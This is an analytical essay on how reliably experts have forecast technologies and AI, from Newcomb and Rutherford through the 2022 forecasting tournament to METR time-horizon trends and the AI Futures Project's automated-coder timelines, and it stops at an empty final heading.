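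### Experts who said it couldn't be done

Confident denials that a technology is possible have a bad reputation, largely because of a few famous examples. In *Side-lights on Astronomy*, as quoted by Today in Science History, the astronomer Simon Newcomb thought it as good as proved that nobody could build a practical machine for flying long distances out of "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force". The site also quotes an article of 22 October 1903 in which he wrote that the twentieth century would quite likely see the natural forces that would let people fly between continents. Eight weeks after that article, the Wright brothers flew a machine made of wood and cloth with a gasoline engine.

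Newcomb thought that flight would take a discovery nobody had yet made, but he didn't say it was impossible. He was wrong about needing a discovery, because the known materials and engines were enough. Many people today take the same position on AGI, that it is possible but needs something fundamentally new.

The physicist Ernest Rutherford made a different mistake. In a speech on 11 September 1933, which Today in Science History quotes from the next day's *Times*, he said that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Rutherford had discovered the atomic nucleus, and according to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he understood better than anyone how much energy it held. But in the experiments of the time, physicists fired particles at atoms and nearly all the particles missed, so the apparatus used far more energy than it released. His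 remark was correct about that method. The first nuclear reactor, which started up nine years later, used a chain reaction in uranium that depended on nuclear fission, which nobody knew about in 1933.

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Arthur C. Clarke distinguished "failures of nerve", in which an expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept what they imply, from failures of imagination, in which the vital facts are still undiscovered. Newcomb's mistake was a failure of nerve, and Rutherford's was a failure of imagination. The distinction is useful in hindsight, but it would not have helped anyone in 1933, because an expert can't check whether vital facts are still missing. Rutherford could have limited his claim to the method he knew about. The claim that language models will never become AGI is limited in this way, so it could be true even if some other method produces AGI in 2040.

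### Goals that never arrived

Other experts were right when they said something couldn't be done. In 1775, the French Academy of Sciences announced it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or proposed solutions to three ancient geometry problems, including squaring the circle. The Academy was right that all four were impossible, although it had no proof. Physicists did not establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and mathematicians did not finish proving the three geometric constructions impossible until 1882.

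The alchemists wanted to turn other metals into gold. They were right that this is physically possible, but their furnaces and acids could never have achieved it. Rutherford made the idea that one element can turn into another respectable with his 1902 theory of radioactive disintegration, which Kragh (2012), in *Rutherford, Radioactivity, and the Atomic Nucleus*, counts among the most important parts of Rutherford's work. Physicists can now make gold from other metals in particle accelerators, but at a cost enormously greater than the gold's value.

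Fusion power has developed slowly, but it has not proved impossible. In 1960, Clarke imagined factories using cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before the end of the century. By 2025, no fusion plant had sold any electricity. Clarke had criticized others for a failure of nerve, but here he was too optimistic.

Some predictions fail because nobody manages to build the technology, and others because hardly anyone wants it. The four worst-rated items on Kahn and Wiener's list included two about human hibernation, which nobody has achieved, and one about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, which engineers could have done but hardly anyone wanted. A forecast that AGI will arrive can fail for either reason, and someone who considers only the engineering will miss the second.

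### Why anecdotes don't add up to a rate

Muehlhauser observes that most arguments about long-range forecasting consist of a few old predictions that look brilliant or foolish, depending on the writer's side. People who believe in AGI like to quote Newcomb and Rutherford, while skeptics prefer fusion and flying cars. We can't use either list to work out how often experts are wrong, because nobody has counted the cases it leaves out.

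Imagine that experts have called 1,000 different things impossible. In one version of history they were wrong about 50 of them, and in another they were wrong about 500. In both versions, somebody writes an entertaining book about the 20 most embarrassing mistakes. The two books could be identical, although the experts' error rate was 5% in one history and 50% in the other. Since the book was equally likely either way, reading it should not change anyone's estimate of the rate. (It does refute the claim that experts are never wrong, for which one example is enough.)

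A correct denial is also much less memorable than a mistaken one. When a physicist in 1950 said that an inventor's engine couldn't work, and it didn't, nobody had a reason to write it down. The skeptics' list of failed promises has the same problem, because failed promises are easier to forget in some fields than in others.

The three systematic studies avoid this by scoring every forecast in a collection. But Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count technologies that arrived without anyone on their list having predicted them. None of the three studies scored a large set of claims that something was impossible, so we have rough success rates only for predictions that a technology would arrive.

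### Three base rates for AGI

Even with good counts, you have to decide which ones apply. Suppose you want the probability that a particular 60-year-old woman will live to 90. She smokes, runs marathons and has two parents in their nineties. Smokers, marathon runners and children of long-lived parents have different survival rates, and she belongs to all three groups. Deciding which group's rate to use is called the reference class problem. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that it affects everyone who uses probability to guide their beliefs, not only people who define probability as a frequency. He thinks part of the puzzle disappears once we accept that all probabilities are conditional, so that there is one probability given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons. But he concedes that this doesn't tell us which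 one to rely on.

Now take the claim that AGI in Davidson's sense will arrive by the end of 2056, 30 years from now. It belongs to at least three classes for which we have figures:

| What kind of claim it is | Source of the figure | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| A long-range forecast about computers or communication | Kahn and Wiener's forecasts, as scored for Albright | 80% |
| A bold forecast, at least 30 years ahead | The three science fiction writers' difficult predictions in Karnofsky: 25 right and 37 wrong | 40% |
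| A goal that an established scientific field is trying to reach | Davidson's central estimate, after 71 years without success: 30 / (300 + 71 + 29) | 7.5% |

Each class is defensible but has an obvious weakness. Many of the computing forecasts were about wider use of existing machines, which is less like AGI. The second class contains predictions that Arb rated as above the trend, oddly detailed or without any trend to go on. These seem closer to AGI, but the success rate excludes 12 ambiguous cases and near misses, and it falls to 34% if all of them count as wrong. The third figure does not account for what AI systems can already do.

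Restricting the reference class to cases that more closely resemble AGI leaves fewer cases to count. AGI would be a machine that reproduces a natural ability by different means, as an airplane does with flight, so one could count only attempts to build such machines. The narrowest class would contain only AGI itself, which provides no past frequency.

The evidence helps a little in choosing a reference class, because it shows which differences between forecasts have mattered. Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Results from Albright and from Kott and Perconti suggest that the field matters too. It is therefore reasonable to prefer a class of forecasts with a similar method, horizon and field, and not to worry about whether they came from a government. This still leaves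 open whether AGI is more like cheap communication or fusion power.

Mixing the classes with equal weights gives about 43%, while putting 80% of the weight on scientific goals and 10% on each of the others gives 18%. The weights are a matter of judgment, but any mixture of these three classes gives between 7.5% and 80%. Anyone whose estimate is outside that range needs to explain what makes AGI different from all three.

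### Dates, directions and extreme odds

Past technology forecasts deserve more trust about whether something will happen than about when. Fye and colleagues found that asking experts produced the highest number of forecasts that eventually came true, but quantitative methods such as extrapolation were better at getting the date right. This matters for AGI because most confident statements about it are expert opinions that include a date.

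Hassabis forecasts that AGI will arrive in two to three years. The midpoint of that range is around the middle of 2029, and 30% of the wait is about nine months, so under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, AGI would have to arrive between the fall of 2028 and early 2030 for his forecast to count as correct. Short-range forecasts met that standard 38% of the time. For a forecast made now that AGI will arrive in 2040, the window would be roughly 2036 to 2044, and forecasts of that length succeeded only 14% of the time.

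This gives a rough idea of how wide the error bars should be. Assume that a technology is as likely to take three times as long as predicted as to take a third as long, and that errors of this kind follow a bell curve. If only 14% of forecasts land within 30% of the mark, then the middle half of the arrivals must spread from about 0.3 to 3.3 times the predicted wait. For the forecast of 2040, that means from about 2030 to 2072. (The range is too wide if many of the failed forecasts were about technologies that never came at all. But in that case the forecaster should also leave a good deal of room for "never".)

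The record also makes extreme probabilities hard to defend. The highest success rate for any category in these studies was 95%, for Kott and Perconti's military forecasts about sensors and information gathering. A person who is 99% sure of AGI by 2056 expects to be right more often than forecasters were in that category. At the low end, Luu's strict scoring gave Kaku 3%, though that includes some safe predictions, and Heinlein got one of his 17 difficult predictions right (6%). A person who gives AGI by 2056 a 1% chance is treating it as less likely than the typical prediction of an unreliable futurist.

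It can be rational to assign a technology a probability far below 1%. Perpetual motion is an example, because it contradicts some of the best-tested laws of physics, and the success rate of past forecasts should not change that estimate. But anyone who puts AGI in the same category needs an equally strong reason, and the arguments from Gödel's theorem, complexity and intractability don't provide one.

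## How well past predictions about AI have done

Predictions about AI are a narrower reference class than technology forecasts in general, and people have been making them since at least 1950. Skeptics usually cite the 1950s and 1960s, when leading researchers expected human-level machines far too soon, while people who think AGI is close usually cite the last five years, when most forecasters underestimated progress. Both groups also rely on some bad evidence. A few of the famous quotations are unreliable or taken out of context, and the best-known statistical result came from a spreadsheet error.

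### The early optimists

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for money to hold the Dartmouth workshop. They wanted about ten people to spend the following summer working out how machines could use language, form concepts and improve themselves, and they expected a significant advance on at least one of these problems. Their proposal badly underestimated the problems, though it did not promise AGI in a summer, as people sometimes say it did. The four organizers knew as much about computers as almost anyone alive, and Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, think the proposal would have looked like the most reliable forecast available at the time, even though they call it wildly inaccurate.

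Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. His best-known forecast was that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People usually date this forecast to 1965, when Simon reprinted the essay containing it in a book, but he wrote the essay in 1960.

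Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, read many of these quotations in their original context. Simon's sentence comes from a passage about how people and machines would divide work. He expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs that involve rough physical surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, or dealing with others face to face. Muehlhauser therefore finds it unclear whether Simon was predicting human-level AI.

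Simon wrongly predicted that machines would be able to do every job by 1980. He also believed that people would still have work, but this qualifies his forecast less than it seems to, because comparative advantage makes the two beliefs consistent. Suppose a machine types 100 pages in the time a person types ten, and lays 12 bricks in the time the person lays ten. The machine is better at both jobs, but it still makes sense to leave the bricklaying to the person, because comparative advantage depends on relative productivity.

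The mathematician I. J. Good stated his forecasts more carefully and still had to revise them. In 1959 he thought a really useful artificial brain would more likely than not arrive within a century, and guessed that if it did, it would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the most difficult scientific problems in about 1978. By 1970 he was predicting a machine far better than any human thinker for about 1994, give or take ten years, which was 16 years later than the date he had given in 1962.

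A reporter may have invented the most extreme quotation from the period. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it when he saw the article, and later said the quotation was made up. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and credits a Stanford robot with abilities it didn't have. Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be substantially solved "within a generation", which was also too early but a much smaller mistake.

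### Contemporaries who doubted them

Most early publications on AI gave no forecast. Muehlhauser suggests that researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it than enthusiasts did. If so, the famous quotations make the field look more optimistic than it was. A 1972 survey, which avoids this problem, asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to AI when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. In the results, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50.

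Only about a quarter of these researchers shared Simon's timescale. The median respondent expected human-level AI between 1992 and 2022, which was too early unless one agrees with Agüera y Arcas that the early large language models were already AGI. The most cautious 42% did best, but their answer, "more than 50 years", was also the easiest to get right because it includes never. Respondents weren't asked how confident they were, so we can't check whether the group was well calibrated.

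The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote the most substantial early criticism, a 1965 report for RAND called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that work on games, translation and problem solving had started well and then stalled, because people do these things partly by judgment that nobody had turned into rules. AI researchers mostly ignored the report or misdescribed it. Muehlhauser expected it to be poor, but concluded after reading it that Dreyfus had been largely correct about the AI of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons.

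Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when other passages show that he meant a computer programmed by the methods of the time. His claim has held up well for those methods but not for digital computers in general, since today's AI systems run on them and have learned from examples much of what programmers couldn't write down as rules.

Anyone judging by credentials in 1965 would have trusted the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and Armstrong and colleagues take this as a warning that good predictors are hard to tell from bad ones. That doesn't mean one should trust outsiders. The librarian Mortimer Taube published a skeptical book in 1961 that argued from Gödel's theorem and from the claim that computers can't have intuition. Muehlhauser found it so unpersuasive that he stopped after four chapters. Taube and Dreyfus were both right to doubt that human-level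 AI was close, but only Dreyfus had a good argument.

Some of the doubters were insiders. Claude Shannon, who had helped to organize the Dartmouth workshop, said in 1961 that recognizing patterns and translating languages might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had an easily described job and only large groups of components performed a function. This describes quite well the neural networks that eventually did both tasks. In 1963 Shannon added that he didn't expect spectacular results from imitating the brain's neurons within a decade or two, which also proved correct.

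### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tried to study AI predictions with statistics instead of anecdotes. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Gaps of fifty years between the predicted dates were common.

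Armstrong and Sotala used the collection to test two popular jokes about AI predictions. The data did not support the joke that AI experts always predict AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. Of the 55 predictions for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of it. There was some support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones were for 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were no different from those of laypeople, or from the predictions that had already proved wrong.

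The comparison with laypeople was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether somebody was an expert. It had a column for how the person had arrived at their date, and one of the eight possible entries was "expert authority". Exactly 62 predictions had that entry. It seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who relied on experts, while experts who offered a model or an argument ended up among the "non-experts". Ray Kurzweil, I. J. Good and three others were in both groups because they had given reasons on some occasions and not on others. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

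Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what kind of person had made them:

| Who made the prediction | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

With the error corrected, the groups look quite different, but this doesn't show which is more accurate. People who think AGI is close have more reason to work on it, so we should expect AGI researchers to give early dates whether or not they know something others don't. The data are also very sparse.

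Three parts of the original result still hold. Predictions of human-level AI vary enormously. They still cluster somewhat at 10 to 25 years ahead, though much less among mainstream AI researchers than among AGI researchers and futurists. Armstrong and Sotala's theoretical reason for distrusting expert dates never depended on the spreadsheet. Research on expertise finds that people become good at judgments when they make them often and soon learn whether they were right, but somebody who predicts AGI in twenty years gets no feedback for most of a career.

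Always predicting that AGI is twenty years away isn't necessarily irrational. If AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, it has a 50% chance of arriving within the next 20 years, no matter how many years have already passed without it. But someone who held this view in 1960 would have put the chance of no AGI by 2010 at only about 18%, so by 2010 they should have started to suspect that 3.4% was too high.

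The clustering may also reflect who was in the collection more than how people in general predict AI. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 individual forecasts in a later version of the collection came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one writer's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three forecasts were made between 1971 and 1992.

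That gap matters for the common complaint that researchers have repeatedly promised human-level AI. In a short study of the field's history, Muehlhauser places the peak of such promises between 1956 and 1973. AI boomed again in the 1980s, but that boom was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one narrow task. One of them was saving the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The phrase "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel at which researchers warned each other not to raise expectations too high.

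If Muehlhauser is right, the field had one major episode of false optimism about AGI before the present wave of optimism, and a fairly small group was responsible for it. This is a reason to distrust confident founders, but one episode is not enough to show that promises of AGI always fail.

### Forecasts that forecasters can be held to

Since 2021, researchers have collected many forecasts with exact questions and probabilities. Sarma and colleagues describe contests that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023, in which people predicted AI's scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated the scores. On MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems, the actual score was far into the upper tail of their predictions. The AI experts had improved by the second year, but the superforecasters' predictions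 were still too low. The crowd on Metaculus did better than either group.

The largest test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. Its 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and the rest experts on various subjects, spent months forecasting and trying to persuade each other. One question asked in what year an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had put on this and three other results:

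| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were too pessimistic about AI but far too optimistic about climate technology, which they forecast in the same months using the same methods. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was.

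Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. Accuracy on the short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with views about long-range risks, including the risk from AI. You can't use the scores so far to tell which camp to believe about the end of the century.

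The tournament also included questions much closer to AGI, most of which are still open. One asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 1% chance and the median AI expert 9%, though only five AI experts answered. If Bostrom does affirm it, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. Otherwise, the superforecasters will have given it 99% against the experts' 91%, so they could win this question without showing much skill.

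Forecasts for a single year ahead have done better. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them fairly junior AI professionals, answered a survey about where AI would be at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results:

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
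| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the level of a human expert's solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

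The forecasters were unusually bullish about AI. Half of them expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. They predicted two of the benchmark scores almost exactly, overestimated one and underestimated two. Despite their bullishness, they predicted only about half of the revenue. They also expected the public to worry about AI more than it did.

Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them later. This is less surprising than it sounds, because one can agree with someone about next year's test scores and disagree about how much the tests have to do with replacing workers. It does mean that a good record on benchmarks gives little support to a person's date for AGI. (Hardly anyone in the survey had really late dates, though, so it can't tell us how committed skeptics would have done.)

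### Thirty years early

The largest recent forecasting error was about mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

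On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that the equations of fluid flow allow a smooth flow to break down in a finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem, followed in November.

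The researchers had predicted a wait of about 29 years, but the actual wait was less than two. An error this large is unusual even for technology forecasting. If errors are as widely spread as those in the long-range forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied, something should arrive that early only about 5% of the time.

Other forecasts were less far off. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of these problems by 2040. That forecast can't be called wrong, but spread evenly over the 15 years, the 60% comes to only 4% a year. Todd gave it 7% by the end of 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave about a one-in-four chance of a solution before 2030, even though the question sets a higher bar: the AI has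 to work independently and a journal has to publish the proof. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the breakthrough, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy".

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem whose solution nobody could forecast. They distinguished progress that takes a lot of ordinary work, which project managers can often estimate quite well, from progress that takes a new insight. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when someone will solve a famous problem, and the age of the Riemann hypothesis suggested that a solution wasn't near. They advised giving forecasts of insights much wider error bars.

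The proof 14 years later supports that advice. But any other insights AGI may need won't necessarily come early too, because the same wide error bars also allow for a very long wait.

### Which groups came closest

Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. By his account, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself.

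| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long it takes people | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
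| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Effect on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: not large yet | Not large yet |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts' median forecast for FrontierMath is 55% by 2027 and 75% by 2030. Oddly, the 421 people in the earlier survey had already forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Todd's forecast was lower than theirs, although he made it in August 2025, more than half a year after they made theirs, and for a date a year later.

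Todd gives two good explanations for his errors. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed that it would partly return to its earlier pace. He also misjudged growth in low scores. When a low score grows by a constant factor, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it more like a step from 10% to 12%. Anyone could have found this second mistake without knowing what would happen. But nobody could have known in early 2025 that the faster trend would last, so assuming a pace between the two trends was sensible, though it turned out to be wrong.

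The leaders of AI companies were the only major group that Todd found too optimistic, and only by a little. When they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) used a stricter standard. By September 2026, it had settled five prominent predictions and counted one as true, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Much of the difference again comes from the scoring standard, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss for the ledger and a near success for Todd.

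Accurate predictions about AI six months ahead are little evidence that predictions three or more years ahead will be accurate. A company's leader who talks about the next six months has often already seen the system that will be released, but nobody has such inside knowledge of a system that doesn't exist yet. This is a reason to doubt the range that Todd's rule gives for AGI. Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, and multiplying that wait by between one and three gives late 2028 to 2035.

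Forecasters also deserve only modest credit for expecting small effects on GDP and employment, because large economies usually change little in 18 months. The Forecasting Research Institute found that predicting no change was more accurate than most individuals' forecasts. Still, Todd correctly predicted small effects, which people with very high expectations for AI could have got wrong.

### What the errors say about AGI

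Forecasters' errors are hard to correct for because their direction has changed over time. According to Muehlhauser, few experts after about 1973 talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because they had learned from the earlier failures. Adding years to every forecast in 2022 to correct for the old optimism would have made the recent errors worse. Subtracting years from every forecast now may likewise make future errors worse.

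The recent errors are also weaker evidence than their number suggests, because they share a cause. All four AI results in the 2022 tournament came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to a single surprise. The evidence therefore favors the AI experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' by a factor closer to that for the Olympiad alone, which is a little under four. If the four results had been independent, the factor would be 65, because superforecasters would have given the whole set a probability of about 1 in 32,000 and AI experts about 1 in 500. FrontierMath and the Millennium problems add less evidence than they seem to for the same reason.

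Most of the early failures concerned AGI or something close to it, while nearly all of the recent successes concern benchmarks and mathematics. A program can excel at one task and still be far from AGI, as happened with chess. Many of the first AI researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 could do almost nothing else. Someone who had underestimated chess programs in 1996 should have changed their mind about AGI only slightly after that win.

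Today's systems are far more general than a chess program, so their successes should count for more as evidence about AGI. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experts disagree about whether the gains in reasoning will extend beyond mathematics and programming, where most of the evidence comes from. Revenue is a better sign of general usefulness, because customers pay for work they need, and forecasters underestimated revenue too. But revenue of $100 billion a year is less than a tenth of one percent of the world's output, while a system that met LEAP's definition of AGI could do most of the work in every office in the world.

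The recent record is a reason to expect AGI earlier, but it doesn't determine how much earlier. Someone in 2022 might have expected AI to master very hard mathematics in 2032 and to be able to do all office work in 2052. AI mastered the mathematics in 2026, after four years instead of ten. If the step from mathematics to office work still takes 20 years, the new date is 2046. If everything is moving two and a half times as fast as they expected, that step takes eight years and the date is 2034. But if AI did well at mathematics mainly because a computer can check the answers, which it can't do for most office work, the step could take longer than 20 years, and 2052 might still be about right.

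## What forecasting models can justify

Several forecasters have built explicit models to estimate when AGI will arrive. Some extend a measured trend to a level at which AI could take over the work of AI researchers, and the best-known group using this method now expects AI to reach that level in 2027. Others multiply the probabilities of all the steps AGI requires and conclude that it almost certainly won't arrive for decades.

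### Measuring the length of tasks

The most widely used trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks that took between one second and 30 hours, then gave the same tasks to AI systems. For each system they fitted a curve:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

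Here t is the time a task takes a person, β sets how fast success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The system's time horizon, h, is the length of task that it completes half the time. If a system has a horizon of two hours and succeeds at 80% of 24-minute tasks, the curve implies that it succeeds at 20% of ten-hour tasks. (These are human times. The AI may need far less.)

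GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had reached 110 minutes. The horizon doubled about every 207 days over the whole period, but growth has sped up. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025.

A 50% success rate is a low standard for an employee. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) estimates that AI reaches a given horizon at 80% success two doublings later than at 50%, or 14 months later at the old rate. The choice of tasks matters more. According to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, AI's horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy to check than on METR's tasks, but two or three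 times shorter on typical work inside AI companies. The horizon also depends on which people are timed, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code.

Mistakes of this kind have a limited effect on a forecast as long as they stay the same size. If every measured horizon is ten times too long, AI is 3.3 doublings further behind than it seems, which is less than two years even at the slow rate. The forecast is off by much more if the gap between test tasks and real work grows. To look for signs of this, Kwa and colleagues scored tasks for "messiness", which includes features such as a changing environment or a lack of clear feedback. AI did worse on the messier tasks but was improving on them about as fast as on the others.

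### From a trend to a date

The AI Futures Project, a small research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Brendan Halstead, turned this trend into a forecast. The first milestone in the forecast is an "automated coder", AI good enough at writing code that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it. A later milestone, the "superhuman AI researcher", applies the same test to the company's researchers. The forecaster has to decide what time horizon corresponds to the first milestone and then count the doublings needed to reach that horizon.

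By April 2026, AI could complete tasks that take a person three hours 80% of the time. If an automated coder needs to complete tasks that take a person a year (about 2,000 working hours), the length of task AI can complete has to double about 9.4 times. That would happen in mid-2029 if the length doubles every four months, and in the fall of 2031 if it doubles every seven. Raising the requirement from one year of work to three adds only six months at the faster rate, so the doubling time affects the date more than a threefold change in the requirement does.

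*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo changed both numbers in the spring of 2026. He shortened his doubling time from 5.5 months to four because new models had kept to the faster trend, and he lowered his threshold from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. In a plain extrapolation, the two changes together bring the date forward by nearly two years. The new models were evidence about the doubling time, but it is much harder to say whether one of them showed that a year-long horizon is enough for an automated coder.

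The group came to see the threshold as a serious weakness. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that there may be no finite time horizon that corresponds to an automated coder. They also noted that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the quantity that doubles is uplift minus 1.

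Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling every five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Getting from 2 − 1 to 20 − 1 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The threshold is easier to defend than a time horizon, but now the starting point is in doubt. A METR study had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, probably too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey averaged 4. Changes in the staff surveys suggested a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Keeping the threshold at 20, these inputs give the following dates:

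| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 3.5 months | Doubling every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | May 2030 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The full model replaces each input with a probability distribution and runs many simulations, which also allow AI to speed up its own development. Each author then adjusts the result for whatever the model leaves out. Halstead, for example, cut the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. The August forecasts all assumed that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible:

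| Chance that an automated coder exists by the date | Kokotajlo | Halstead | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | January 2027 | January 2027 | June 2027 |
| 50% | November 2027 | January 2029 | January 2030 |
| 90% | April 2030 | January 2050 | October 2070 |

Three people who built the same model and argued about it with each other disagree by 40 years about the date by which they are 90% sure AGI will have arrived. Their disagreement comes from inputs and adjustments that the data don't settle. Kokotajlo was encouraged that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him almost the same date, but he had guessed the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already thought.

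### Grading the scenario

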